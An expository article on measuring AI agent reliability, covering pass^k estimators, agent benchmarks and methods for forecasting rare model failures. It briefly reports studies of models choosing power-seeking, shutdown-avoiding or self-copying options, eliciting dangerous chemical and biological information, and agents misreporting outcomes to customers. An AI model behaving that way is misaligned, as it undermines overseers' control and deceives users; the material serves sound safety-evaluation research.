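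### Dozens or hundreds of instructions

In Eliav's experiment, the share of responses that followed every rule fell to zero by 80 rules, for every model, layout and placement. Each model gave 160 responses to prompts with 80 rules. If a model had followed each rule independently 99% of the time, about 45% of those responses would have followed all 80. At 95% per rule, under 2% would have.

The zeros therefore can't come from a model that follows each rule independently at a high rate, but they don't identify the cause. One rule that a model nearly always breaks, or two that contradict each other, would also produce a score of zero. Once every response contains a violation, the score is zero whether a layout causes two violations or 20, so the share of rules followed is more informative.

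IFScale (Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 2025) uses that share to score business reports that must include between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's summary, even the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500, and most errors were omissions. As the number of words grew, OpenAI's o3 was almost flawless up to a threshold and then worsened quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o declined exponentially. For a model like o3, a test with 50 instructions could give a very misleading forecast for 200.

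Kutomanov's own experiment was designed to make the instructions equally difficult. Each rule tells GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checks every replacement. Across 642,430 replacements, the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Compliance therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. A model may be able to follow an airline policy with 80 rules if only five apply to most conversations.

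Agents already receive long instructions. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark based on agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. By the product rule, following each constraint 90% of the time would give a result that low. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting a task into smaller ones with shorter instructions.

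### Position in the list

Purpura and colleagues found that most models followed instructions near the start of the list more reliably, but Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. For Claude and Gemini, compliance peaked at position 19 and dropped sharply at position 20.

Part of this pattern could come from the length of the list. Every prompt has a first instruction, but only prompts with 20 instructions have a twentieth, so compliance at later positions is measured only on longer, more demanding lists. If the 4,000 prompts are spread evenly over the 20 lengths, about 200 of them have a twentieth instruction, and a rate near 93% would have a standard error of almost two percentage points. A cleaner test would keep the same instructions and change only their order.

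*Order Matters* (2025) rearranges the constraints in this way. Models of different sizes and designs did best when the hardest constraints came first, as Kutomanov reports. In IFScale, the effect of position depended on the number of instructions. Models violated early and late instructions about equally often in short lists, violated late ones noticeably more often at 150 to 200 instructions, and failed evenly throughout the longest lists. A test of position on a short system prompt therefore can't show where a rule should go in a long one.

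The airline can run the same conversations, changing only whether the confirmation rule comes first, in the middle or last. It could also state the rule twice. Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal (2026) in which compliance fell as the number of requirements grew, and repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%.

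## Success on every one of k trials

Suppose the airline's assistant asks for confirmation 90% of the time. It might skip the question occasionally for every kind of request, or always for one kind of booking and never for the others. The two patterns have the same average but very different values of pass^k, the chance that all k trials of the same task succeed.

### pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, where each trial is a whole conversation. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. The agent can't see this instruction. Together, the instruction and the written policy allow only one correct final state of the database.

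Every trial of a task starts from the same database and customer instruction. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between trials came from the customer's wording. pass^k in τ-bench therefore measures whether an agent handles the same request correctly however the conversation goes.

The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. For a task on which each independent trial succeeds with probability p,

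pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. With p = 0.8 and k = 3, pass^k is 51% and pass@k is 99%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can generate three versions of some code, run the unit tests and keep one that passes. It is of little use to the airline, because an unconfirmed change has already altered a booking by the time anyone notices it.

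The names pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives GPT-4o's τ-bench results as 61% for pass@1 and 25% for "pass@8". The second figure must be pass^8, because extra attempts can't make at least one success less likely. For any set of tasks, pass^k can't exceed the single-trial rate, which can't exceed pass@k.

In 2024, GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested. It solved 61.2% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight trials, was under 25%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

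### Estimating pass^k from n trials

Suppose the airline runs one conversation n times and the assistant complies in c of the runs. If someone picks k different runs at random, the chance that all k are compliant is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Yao and colleagues use this as their estimate of pass^k for a task and average it over tasks. For 19 compliant runs out of 20 and k = 8, it gives 12/20, or 60%, since a random group of eight avoids the one failure 12 times in 20.

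The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals pᵏ on average over repeated experiments. It is the average score over all possible groups of k runs, where a group scores 1 if all its runs comply and 0 otherwise. Each group contains k different, independent runs, so its expected score is pᵏ. Overlaps between groups make their scores correlated, but they don't change the expected value of the average. The same argument applied to failures gives the unbiased estimate of pass@k, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

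A simpler estimate substitutes the measured rate for p, giving (c/n)ᵏ. Milletarì and Kundu describe this plug-in estimate as picking k runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times. The estimate is too high on average because pᵏ curves upwards. A measured rate above the true one raises the estimate by more than a measured rate the same distance below lowers it.

If p = 0.5, the true pass^2 is 25%. The plug-in estimate from two trials is 100% after two successes, 25% after one and 0% after none, so its average is ¼ × 100% + ½ × 25%, or 37.5%. The bias can also be large at high compliance rates. If p = 0.95, the true pass^20 is 36%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 trials averages 52%.

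For a single task, even the unbiased estimate is imprecise. Milletarì and Kundu give its variance as

Σᵣ [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), for r from 1 to k.

The term in brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have exactly r runs in common. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the true value of pass^8 is 43%, and the standard error is 50 percentage points with eight runs and 28 points with 20. Running one conversation 20 times therefore gives only a very rough estimate of pass^8. Averaging over 100 such conversations would reduce the standard error to about three points.

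If the tasks are independent draws from a wider population, the forecaster also has to account for how much pᵏ varies between tasks. The method for the mean rate works here too, with each task's unbiased estimate of pᵏ in place of its measured rate.

### Why the average rate isn't enough

Here are four ways in which the compliance probability could vary between tasks, all with an average of 90%. The two in the middle use the Beta distribution, for which

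pass^k = [α/(α + β)] × [(α + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)].

| How p varies between tasks | Tasks with p above 0.99 | Tasks with p below 0.5 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 9% | 0.2% | 53% | almost 100% |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 62% | 8% | 76% | 98% |
| 90% of tasks always pass, 10% never do | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

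If the average success rate is 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43%, the average raised to the eighth power, only if all tasks are equally difficult, and 90% only if the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. The same ambiguity made reliable@10 for reworded prompts harder to interpret.

For a given average success rate, a higher pass^k means that the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. In the last row, the assistant gets the same result each time it tries a request. One customer in ten has a request that it always gets wrong, so asking again doesn't help. The airline could identify those requests and send them to a human agent. In the first row, any request may succeed or fail, so the airline would do better to check every change before it takes effect.

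An assistant can therefore have a high pass^k and still fail some tasks every time. An airline that bought the assistant with the highest pass^8 could have the most customers who never get the right treatment, so it should also check how many tasks the assistant never completes.

pass^k also doesn't answer every question about an unbroken run. It applies when the same task comes up k times. If eight different customers arrive, each drawn at random from the mix, the chance that the assistant complies with all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%, in every row of the table. For a day with 1,000 randomly drawn customers, even an average rate of 99.9% gives only a 37% chance of no violations, whether the failures are concentrated or not.

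### Thinkingbox: 20 trials of 507 tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox-Bench, a test that makes these patterns visible in current models. The team released it in August and has since revised it. Its 507 tasks are set in five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk. The team based the tasks on confidential support cases but invented all the records. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times.

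As in τ-bench, a language model (GPT-5.4-mini) plays the customer, and success requires the final database to match the correct one exactly. Thirty tasks also set requirements for the final reply, such as not disclosing confidential information.

Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best single-trial rate, 66.50%, and a pass^20 of 47.53%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, fell from 57.37% to 17.60%. Both drops would be much larger if a model had the same chance of success on every task. With a 66.5% chance on each task, Claude Opus 5's pass^20 would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. The tasks must therefore vary widely in difficulty for any one model.

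The published pass^20 figures need careful interpretation because they are plug-in estimates. Li and colleagues say they chose this estimate because the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, and so hardly separates weak models. But under the plug-in estimate, a task passed in 19 of 20 trials counts as 0.36 of a success in pass^20, even though the model failed it once.

When k equals the number of trials, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed in every trial. For Kimi-K3, that is 68 of 507 tasks, or 13.4%, well below the published 17.60%. For Claude Opus 5, the published figure is exactly that share, 241/507. The plug-in estimate would almost certainly have been higher, since the model passed another 160 tasks in some trials but not all. The table seems to mix the two estimates, so comparing the task counts is fairer.

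| Model | Single-trial rate | Passed all 20 | Passed some | Passed none | Unbiased pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 7.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same single-trial rate, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed in every trial, and nearly five times as many that it failed in every trial. Astra is close to the all-or-nothing row of the earlier table, and Kimi-K3 is nearer to the row with equally difficult tasks. A business that can check each result and discard the bad ones would do better with Kimi-K3, which passed 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra. A business where every attempt takes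 effect would probably prefer Astra, if it could identify the 147 tasks first.

Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed can be solved. There were only 31 tasks that Kimi-K3 never passed, so it must have passed at least 116 of these. Astra apparently makes the same mistake each time it tries one of them, perhaps because it always reads some rule or record the same way. Running more trials of Astra would be a poor way to find a solution.

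Training can change how pass rates are spread across tasks as well as their average. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on separate tasks from the same environment. The training raised its single-trial pass rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. Its pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but its pass@20 hardly changed, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Pass rates fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks and rose on 69, though some of these changes will be due to chance.

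### What a successful trial shows

So far, success has meant completing the task correctly, which depends on both the agent's ability and whether it follows the policy. An agent can fail because it chose the wrong lamp from a list or because it broke a rule. It can also break a rule and still pass. In τ-bench, for example, an agent can skip the confirmation and pass if it makes the right change.

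Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the mix depends on the setting. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 20 points on the airline tasks, but by only 4.4 points on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. A high pass^k on the retail tasks would therefore be weak evidence that an agent follows written rules. The team examined 36 of GPT-4o's retail failures and attributed about a quarter to wrong decisions about what the policy allowed or required. More than half came from wrong details, such as an incorrect price or the wrong item. In most of the rest, the agent completed only part of the request.

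Thinkingbox used fixed rules to sort each failed run into one of four categories. On average, 80% went into "tool usage", meaning the agent hit a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup and didn't recover. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. The rules check for this category first, so a run that also contained a policy violation would still count as a tool failure. These figures therefore don't measure how often the models disobeyed.

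Success is also weak evidence that the agent was honest with the customer. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the program checks only the database, so an agent that makes the correct change and then tells the customer something false about it will pass. Failed runs can also look successful. Across 12 models, 81% of failed runs ended normally after at least one tool call intended to change the records, so the airline can't rely on a polite closing message to identify which conversations went wrong.

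An airline that wants pass^k for its confirmation rule has to grade each run on that rule. It can reuse the transcripts to calculate one pass^k for completing the task and another for asking for confirmation first.

### Faulty tasks and faulty trials

A task with a wrong answer key can look like a task that is beyond the model. If the key rejects every correct result, a perfect agent will fail all k trials, and both pass^k and pass@k will fall by that task's full share of the benchmark. If the key instead matches a common mistake, an agent that makes the mistake can pass all k trials, which raises both scores.

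Researchers at Princeton University identified faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. If those faults made all 24 tasks impossible to pass, no agent could score above 52% at any k.

Repeated trials help to find such tasks. Yao and colleagues used their repeated runs of the retail tasks to pick out those with few or no successes and check them. They still found typos or ambiguities behind four of the 40 tasks that GPT-4o failed in a later run. Trying several models helps too. In Thinkingbox, at most 31 tasks can be impossible, because Kimi-K3 passed all the others at least once. (A pass doesn't show that the answer key is right, only that it is possible to satisfy it.)

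pass^k is also very sensitive to occasional errors in the test itself. Thinkingbox counts a failed connection to the model as a failed trial. If this happened in just 0.5% of trials, a flawless agent would have at least one failure in 20 on about 10% of tasks, and the unbiased pass^20 would drop from 100% to 90%. The single-trial rate would drop by only half a point.

The simulated customer can also cause failures. Li and colleagues had two language models check almost 20,000 of its messages for claims that contradicted its instructions or had no support in the conversation. The models flagged 6.3% of the messages. Two human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags in a sample, so the true share is probably smaller. The flagged share was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4. Some of the difference in pass^20 between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 could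 therefore come from the customer, although nobody has measured how often such a message turns a success into a failure.

### When trials are not independent

Both formulas assume that trials of the same task are independent. To help ensure this, Thinkingbox restores the database and opens a fresh set of tools before each trial, so an earlier attempt can't leave a half-finished refund behind. Trials can still be dependent if a common cause affects their outcomes.

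Suppose the assistant complies 99% of the time on days when the server is quiet and 81% on busy days, and that half of all days are busy, so the average is 90%. If the airline runs eight trials of a conversation, each on a different random day, the assistant will comply in all eight 43% of the time. If the airline runs all eight on the same random day, the assistant will comply in all of them (0.99⁸ + 0.81⁸)/2, or 55%, of the time. A test completed in one afternoon would overstate how often the assistant complies with all eight requests when they are spread over a month. Running some trials on different days would reveal the difference.

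Khanal and colleagues report systematic violations of the independence assumption. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks of different lengths, with three trials of each task. Their evidence is that success fell faster with length than it would if each step failed independently at a constant rate. For example, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, the model would have solved 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of the long tasks, but it solved 22.2%.

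That comparison concerns the steps within one run, so it doesn't show whether one run's outcome affects another's, which is what matters for pass^k. Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to an agent's tendency to persist in a mistake. But the 33.0% prediction already assumes that a single mistake ruins the run, so what happens after the mistake can't lower success any further. The shortfall may instead arise because the steps in long tasks are harder.

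Khanal and colleagues' pilot contains a clear example of trials with a common cause. Three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. This inflated their success rates by up to 15%, and the team moved to paid access for the main study.

### Wider measures of reliability

Repeating a task measures only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. According to Milletarì and Kundu, the paper found that greater capability doesn't necessarily bring a matching gain in reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures consistency, robustness and fault tolerance, but it tested only two models on short tasks, according to Khanal and colleagues.

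pass^k belongs under consistency. It gives no information about how bad the failures are. An assistant that changes the wrong passenger's booking once in 20 trials gets the same score as one that forgets once to mention a baggage fee, if both omissions fail the check.

Khanal and colleagues also examine task length. In their study, the average single-trial success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on those of two hours or more. The size of the drop varied greatly with the type of work. On a scale that gives credit for partial completion, software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A pass^k measured on short conversations may therefore be too high for long ones, by an amount that depends on the type of work.

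The paper also proposes a "variance amplification factor", which is the variance in success on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones. The four best models scored between 2.37 and 2.60, and the paper interprets a high value as a sign of capability. However, the factor adds little to the average success rates, because the variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The best models' success rates were roughly 94% on the shorter tasks and 83% on the longer ones, which give variances of 0.056 and 0.141 and a ratio of about 2.5.

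### More trials than anyone has run

The unbiased estimate exists only when k is no larger than n, the number of trials run. An airline that ran 20 trials of each conversation can estimate pass^20, but it may want to know about the next thousand times a customer presses the button. *Extrapolation Is an Assumption* (Dewasurendra, 2026) examines the same problem for pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu describe it as dealing with the limits on what data can establish beyond the number of trials run.

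A small example shows why there are limits. Suppose the airline ran only two trials of each conversation, but used so many conversations that it knew pass^1 and pass^2 exactly. It still couldn't tell the following two assistants apart.

| How p varies between conversations | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.944 for 95.3% of conversations, 0 for the rest | 90% | 85% | 60% | 0.3% |
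| p = 1 for 80% of conversations, 0.5 for the rest | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% |

These are the extreme cases for pass^8, so any other spread with the same pass^1 and pass^2 gives a value between 60% and 80%. Testing more conversations wouldn't narrow that range, but running more trials of each would, since n trials per conversation are enough to estimate pass^1 through pass^n. The range for pass^100 would take many more trials to narrow.

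The plug-in estimate hides this problem because it gives an answer for any k. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it puts the chance of another thousand successes at 100%. A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior puts the chance of even 20 more successes at 21/41, or 51%. The plug-in estimate is clearly too high, though the uniform prior may be too pessimistic for a task that most models do well.

Fitting a Beta distribution to the results for all tasks also gives an answer for any k, but for large k it depends on the shape of the curve very close to p = 1, where the data are weakest. A conversation with p = 0.99 passes 20 trials in a row 82% of the time, and one with p = 0.9999 does so 99.8% of the time, so both will usually pass all 20. Over 1,000 trials, the first has about a 0.004% chance of passing every time, and the second about 90%.

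## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the airline's assistant changes a booking without confirmation once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 randomly drawn conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a failure. A million conversations would include about ten failures, and the chance of including none is e⁻¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 22,000.

A test without a failure supports only an upper bound on the failure rate. By the rule of three, 1,000 conversations without a failure are consistent with any rate up to about 0.3%, or anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures in the next million conversations. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people now use language models so heavily that events nobody saw in development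 are likely to become prominent in deployment.

To narrow this range, a forecaster can measure how close each conversation came to failing, or make failures more common by a known factor.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, measure how close a model comes to failing on each query (their word for a prompt). They use the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a specified undesired behaviour. If that behaviour is breaking the airline's rule, the elicitation probability is 1 − p(x). Queries with elicitation probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹² will both almost certainly pass a single trial, but the first is 100 million times as likely to fail.

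The method has six steps, all using natural logarithms.

1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, from −3.1 at p = 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.37 at p = 0.5, and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
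4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. For n deployment queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert that score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))). This is the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.

Jones and colleagues don't state the formula in step 3. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum inferred it from one of the graphs in Jones and colleagues' paper.

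The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws, once rescaled, follows a distribution from one of three families. In the Gumbel family, log S approaches a straight line far into the tail. The theory doesn't determine which family applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a model's error falls predictably as computing power grows. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

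In an example with invented numbers, the airline tests 1,000 conversations. The highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴, the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶, and the scores between them lie on a straight line. The fit gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

| Number of conversations (n) | Score that one in n exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (within the test) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
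| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 0.065 |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ to 10^−2.67. The airline has seen no failure, and even its riskiest test conversation would fail only once in 10,000 runs, but it should expect the riskiest of 100,000 conversations to fail about once in 60 runs.

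The forecast depends heavily on a few scores. If the highest test probability had been 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, and the other scores had shifted so that they still fell on a straight line, the forecast for 100,000 conversations would have fallen from 0.017 to 0.003.

The same line yields two more forecasts. One is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold, which Jones and colleagues call the behaviour frequency. In the example, one conversation in 100,000 exceeds 0.017. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries runs once:

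1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when no query is individually risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each would give out dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save compute, the team usually calculated the probability of one fixed answer, or of a key word within it, which takes a single pass through the model.

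The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The errors here are given as factors by which the forecasts were too high or too low, converted from the paper's average errors in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
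| Chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |

The tail method is clearly better, but an error of a factor of 47 is large. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these errors would make no practical difference, because some of the probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short summary of the paper, gives a higher figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

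For forecasts of the highest probability among 10,000 queries, using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 reduced the typical error from a factor of about 140 to a factor of 19. The method guessed too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Guessing too high is safer for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but this tendency also means that the forecasts are biased.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring real failures. The team sampled at least 100 outputs per query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the highest rate in the test would remain the highest. But these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were high enough to detect by sampling.

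The second set of behaviours concerned misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, and one option in each question meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The tail method's forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has pushed that probability above 0.5. The tail method's advantage was smaller in those cases, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18.

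Jones and colleagues say these forecasts extend up to three orders of magnitude in query volume. The longest extrapolation of the highest probability was from 100 queries to 90,000. They suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked this, because doing so would take billions of queries.

### When the test misses a kind of query

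The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they differ, but Schwarzer and Niekum did, using a game in which a model must keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the other families, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

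Even a random sample from the right distribution can miss a rare cause of failure. Suppose one airline conversation in 5,000 includes a forwarded email in which someone else writes "yes, go ahead", and the assistant sometimes takes this as the customer's confirmation. A random test of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of including no such email, while 100,000 conversations will include about 20. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary conversations, and the line fitted to them doesn't account for the emails.

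### When the tail changes shape

Even if the test includes every kind of query, the forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight well beyond the last test score. If the scores of rarer queries rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. The line also has no ceiling, so given enough queries, it always predicts that one will have an elicitation probability near 1. That would be wrong for an airline whose software blocks most unconfirmed changes before they take effect.

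Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts. They forecast how likely a model was to start its reply with an offensive word. For each of eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

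This is a harsh test of the method. The forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test by Jones and colleagues, and the ten highest of 44 scores are hardly a tail. Reporting each model at its worst deployment size also makes the method look worse. In a separate analysis of WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum always extrapolated to ten times the size of the test. For the probability of a harmful token, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Adding the same safety margin to every forecast therefore can't correct the method.

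A developer with enough data can check the line's shape directly. The airline could treat 1,000 of its 20,000 test conversations as the whole test, forecast the highest score among the other 19,000, and repeat this with different random splits. Accurate forecasts would support the line up to about 19,000 conversations, but they wouldn't show that it continues to a million.

### When small probabilities are hard to measure

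Calculating the exact probability of one fixed answer takes little compute, but the result leaves out other replies that mean the same thing. The probability that the assistant says exactly "Your flight has been moved" excludes "All done, you're on Friday's flight", and the total probability of all such replies could be many times higher. The fixed answer's probability can still be useful if it rises and falls with that total. For an agent, it covers only one step, and the outcome of the whole episode also depends on what the customer writes and what the tools return.

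Sampling measures the right behaviour but can't detect very low probabilities. With 100 outputs per query, most queries with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will produce no failures, and a measured rate of zero has no finite score.

Sampling noise can also produce an apparent tail when all queries are equally risky. Suppose 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and a tester samples each one 100 times. The ten highest measured rates will typically all be at least 4%. A line through their scores would wrongly predict even higher rates in a larger deployment.

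Sampling also requires many outputs. The airline could instead use the same number of outputs to run 100,000 different conversations once each. If none failed, that would bound the average failure rate at 3 in 100,000, with no assumption about the shape of a tail. But the airline would lose its estimates for individual conversations, which it needs to know how bad the worst one could be.

### Testing risky cases more often

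If the airline knows which conversations are risky, it can test more of them and correct for this afterwards. This is stratified sampling. The airline divides its conversations into groups, measures the failure rate fₕ in each group, and weights it by the group's share wₕ of real traffic:

overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose the airline runs 500 conversations that include a forwarded email, and the assistant wrongly changes the booking in 25 of them, a failure rate of 5%. Since such conversations make up one in 5,000 of the total, they contribute 0.05/5,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall failure rate. A test of 1,000 random conversations would almost certainly have missed this failure.

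If the airline runs only 500 ordinary conversations and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is still about 0.6%, and the bound for all conversations is about the same. Stratified sampling gives a precise estimate of the risks the airline thought of, but little information about other risks.

Importance sampling extends this idea from groups to individual outputs. The tester samples from an altered distribution q in which failures are common, and weights each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under q. The average of the weighted results over all samples approaches the true failure rate as the number of samples grows.

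Suppose a model violates the rule exactly when its reply begins with "Done", which happens with probability 0.0001. A tester who samples 500 ordinary replies has only about a 5% chance of seeing a violation. The tester then alters the model so that it starts with "Done" half the time but otherwise behaves the same way. About 250 of 500 replies will now be violations, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's violation probability.

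Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. They made the altered model by adding a vector to the original's activations to shift its output towards harmful answers. To keep the weights from varying too much, they could mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

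Researchers tested five models on 313 harmful requests, sampling 10,000 answers to each as a reference. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in a single greedy run, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. Importance sampling generally matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

The method requires the model's weights, so the airline couldn't use it on a model it reaches only through a company's interface. The method also needs an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

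Grading errors can distort the estimate more than in ordinary sampling. In the example above, a compliant reply that begins with "Before" has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. If the grader mistakes one such reply for a violation, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.004, 40 times too high.

An accurate estimate for one query also doesn't carry over to similar queries. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude, in one case from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. They then used a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest probability in the other 70%, with good results. But the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and with 25 rewordings per request, nearly every request must have appeared in both, so this was a much easier test of extrapolation than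 the forecasts by Jones and colleagues.

### Searching inputs or extrapolating activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures that depend on a rare input. Their models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the prompt, and a "failure" meant choosing one particular token. Each prompt was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions. Because the models had only one, two or four layers, the researchers could run about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution to find the true probabilities. They kept target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

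Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts. The simpler one samples a token more often if it tends to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts that give the target a high score. The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

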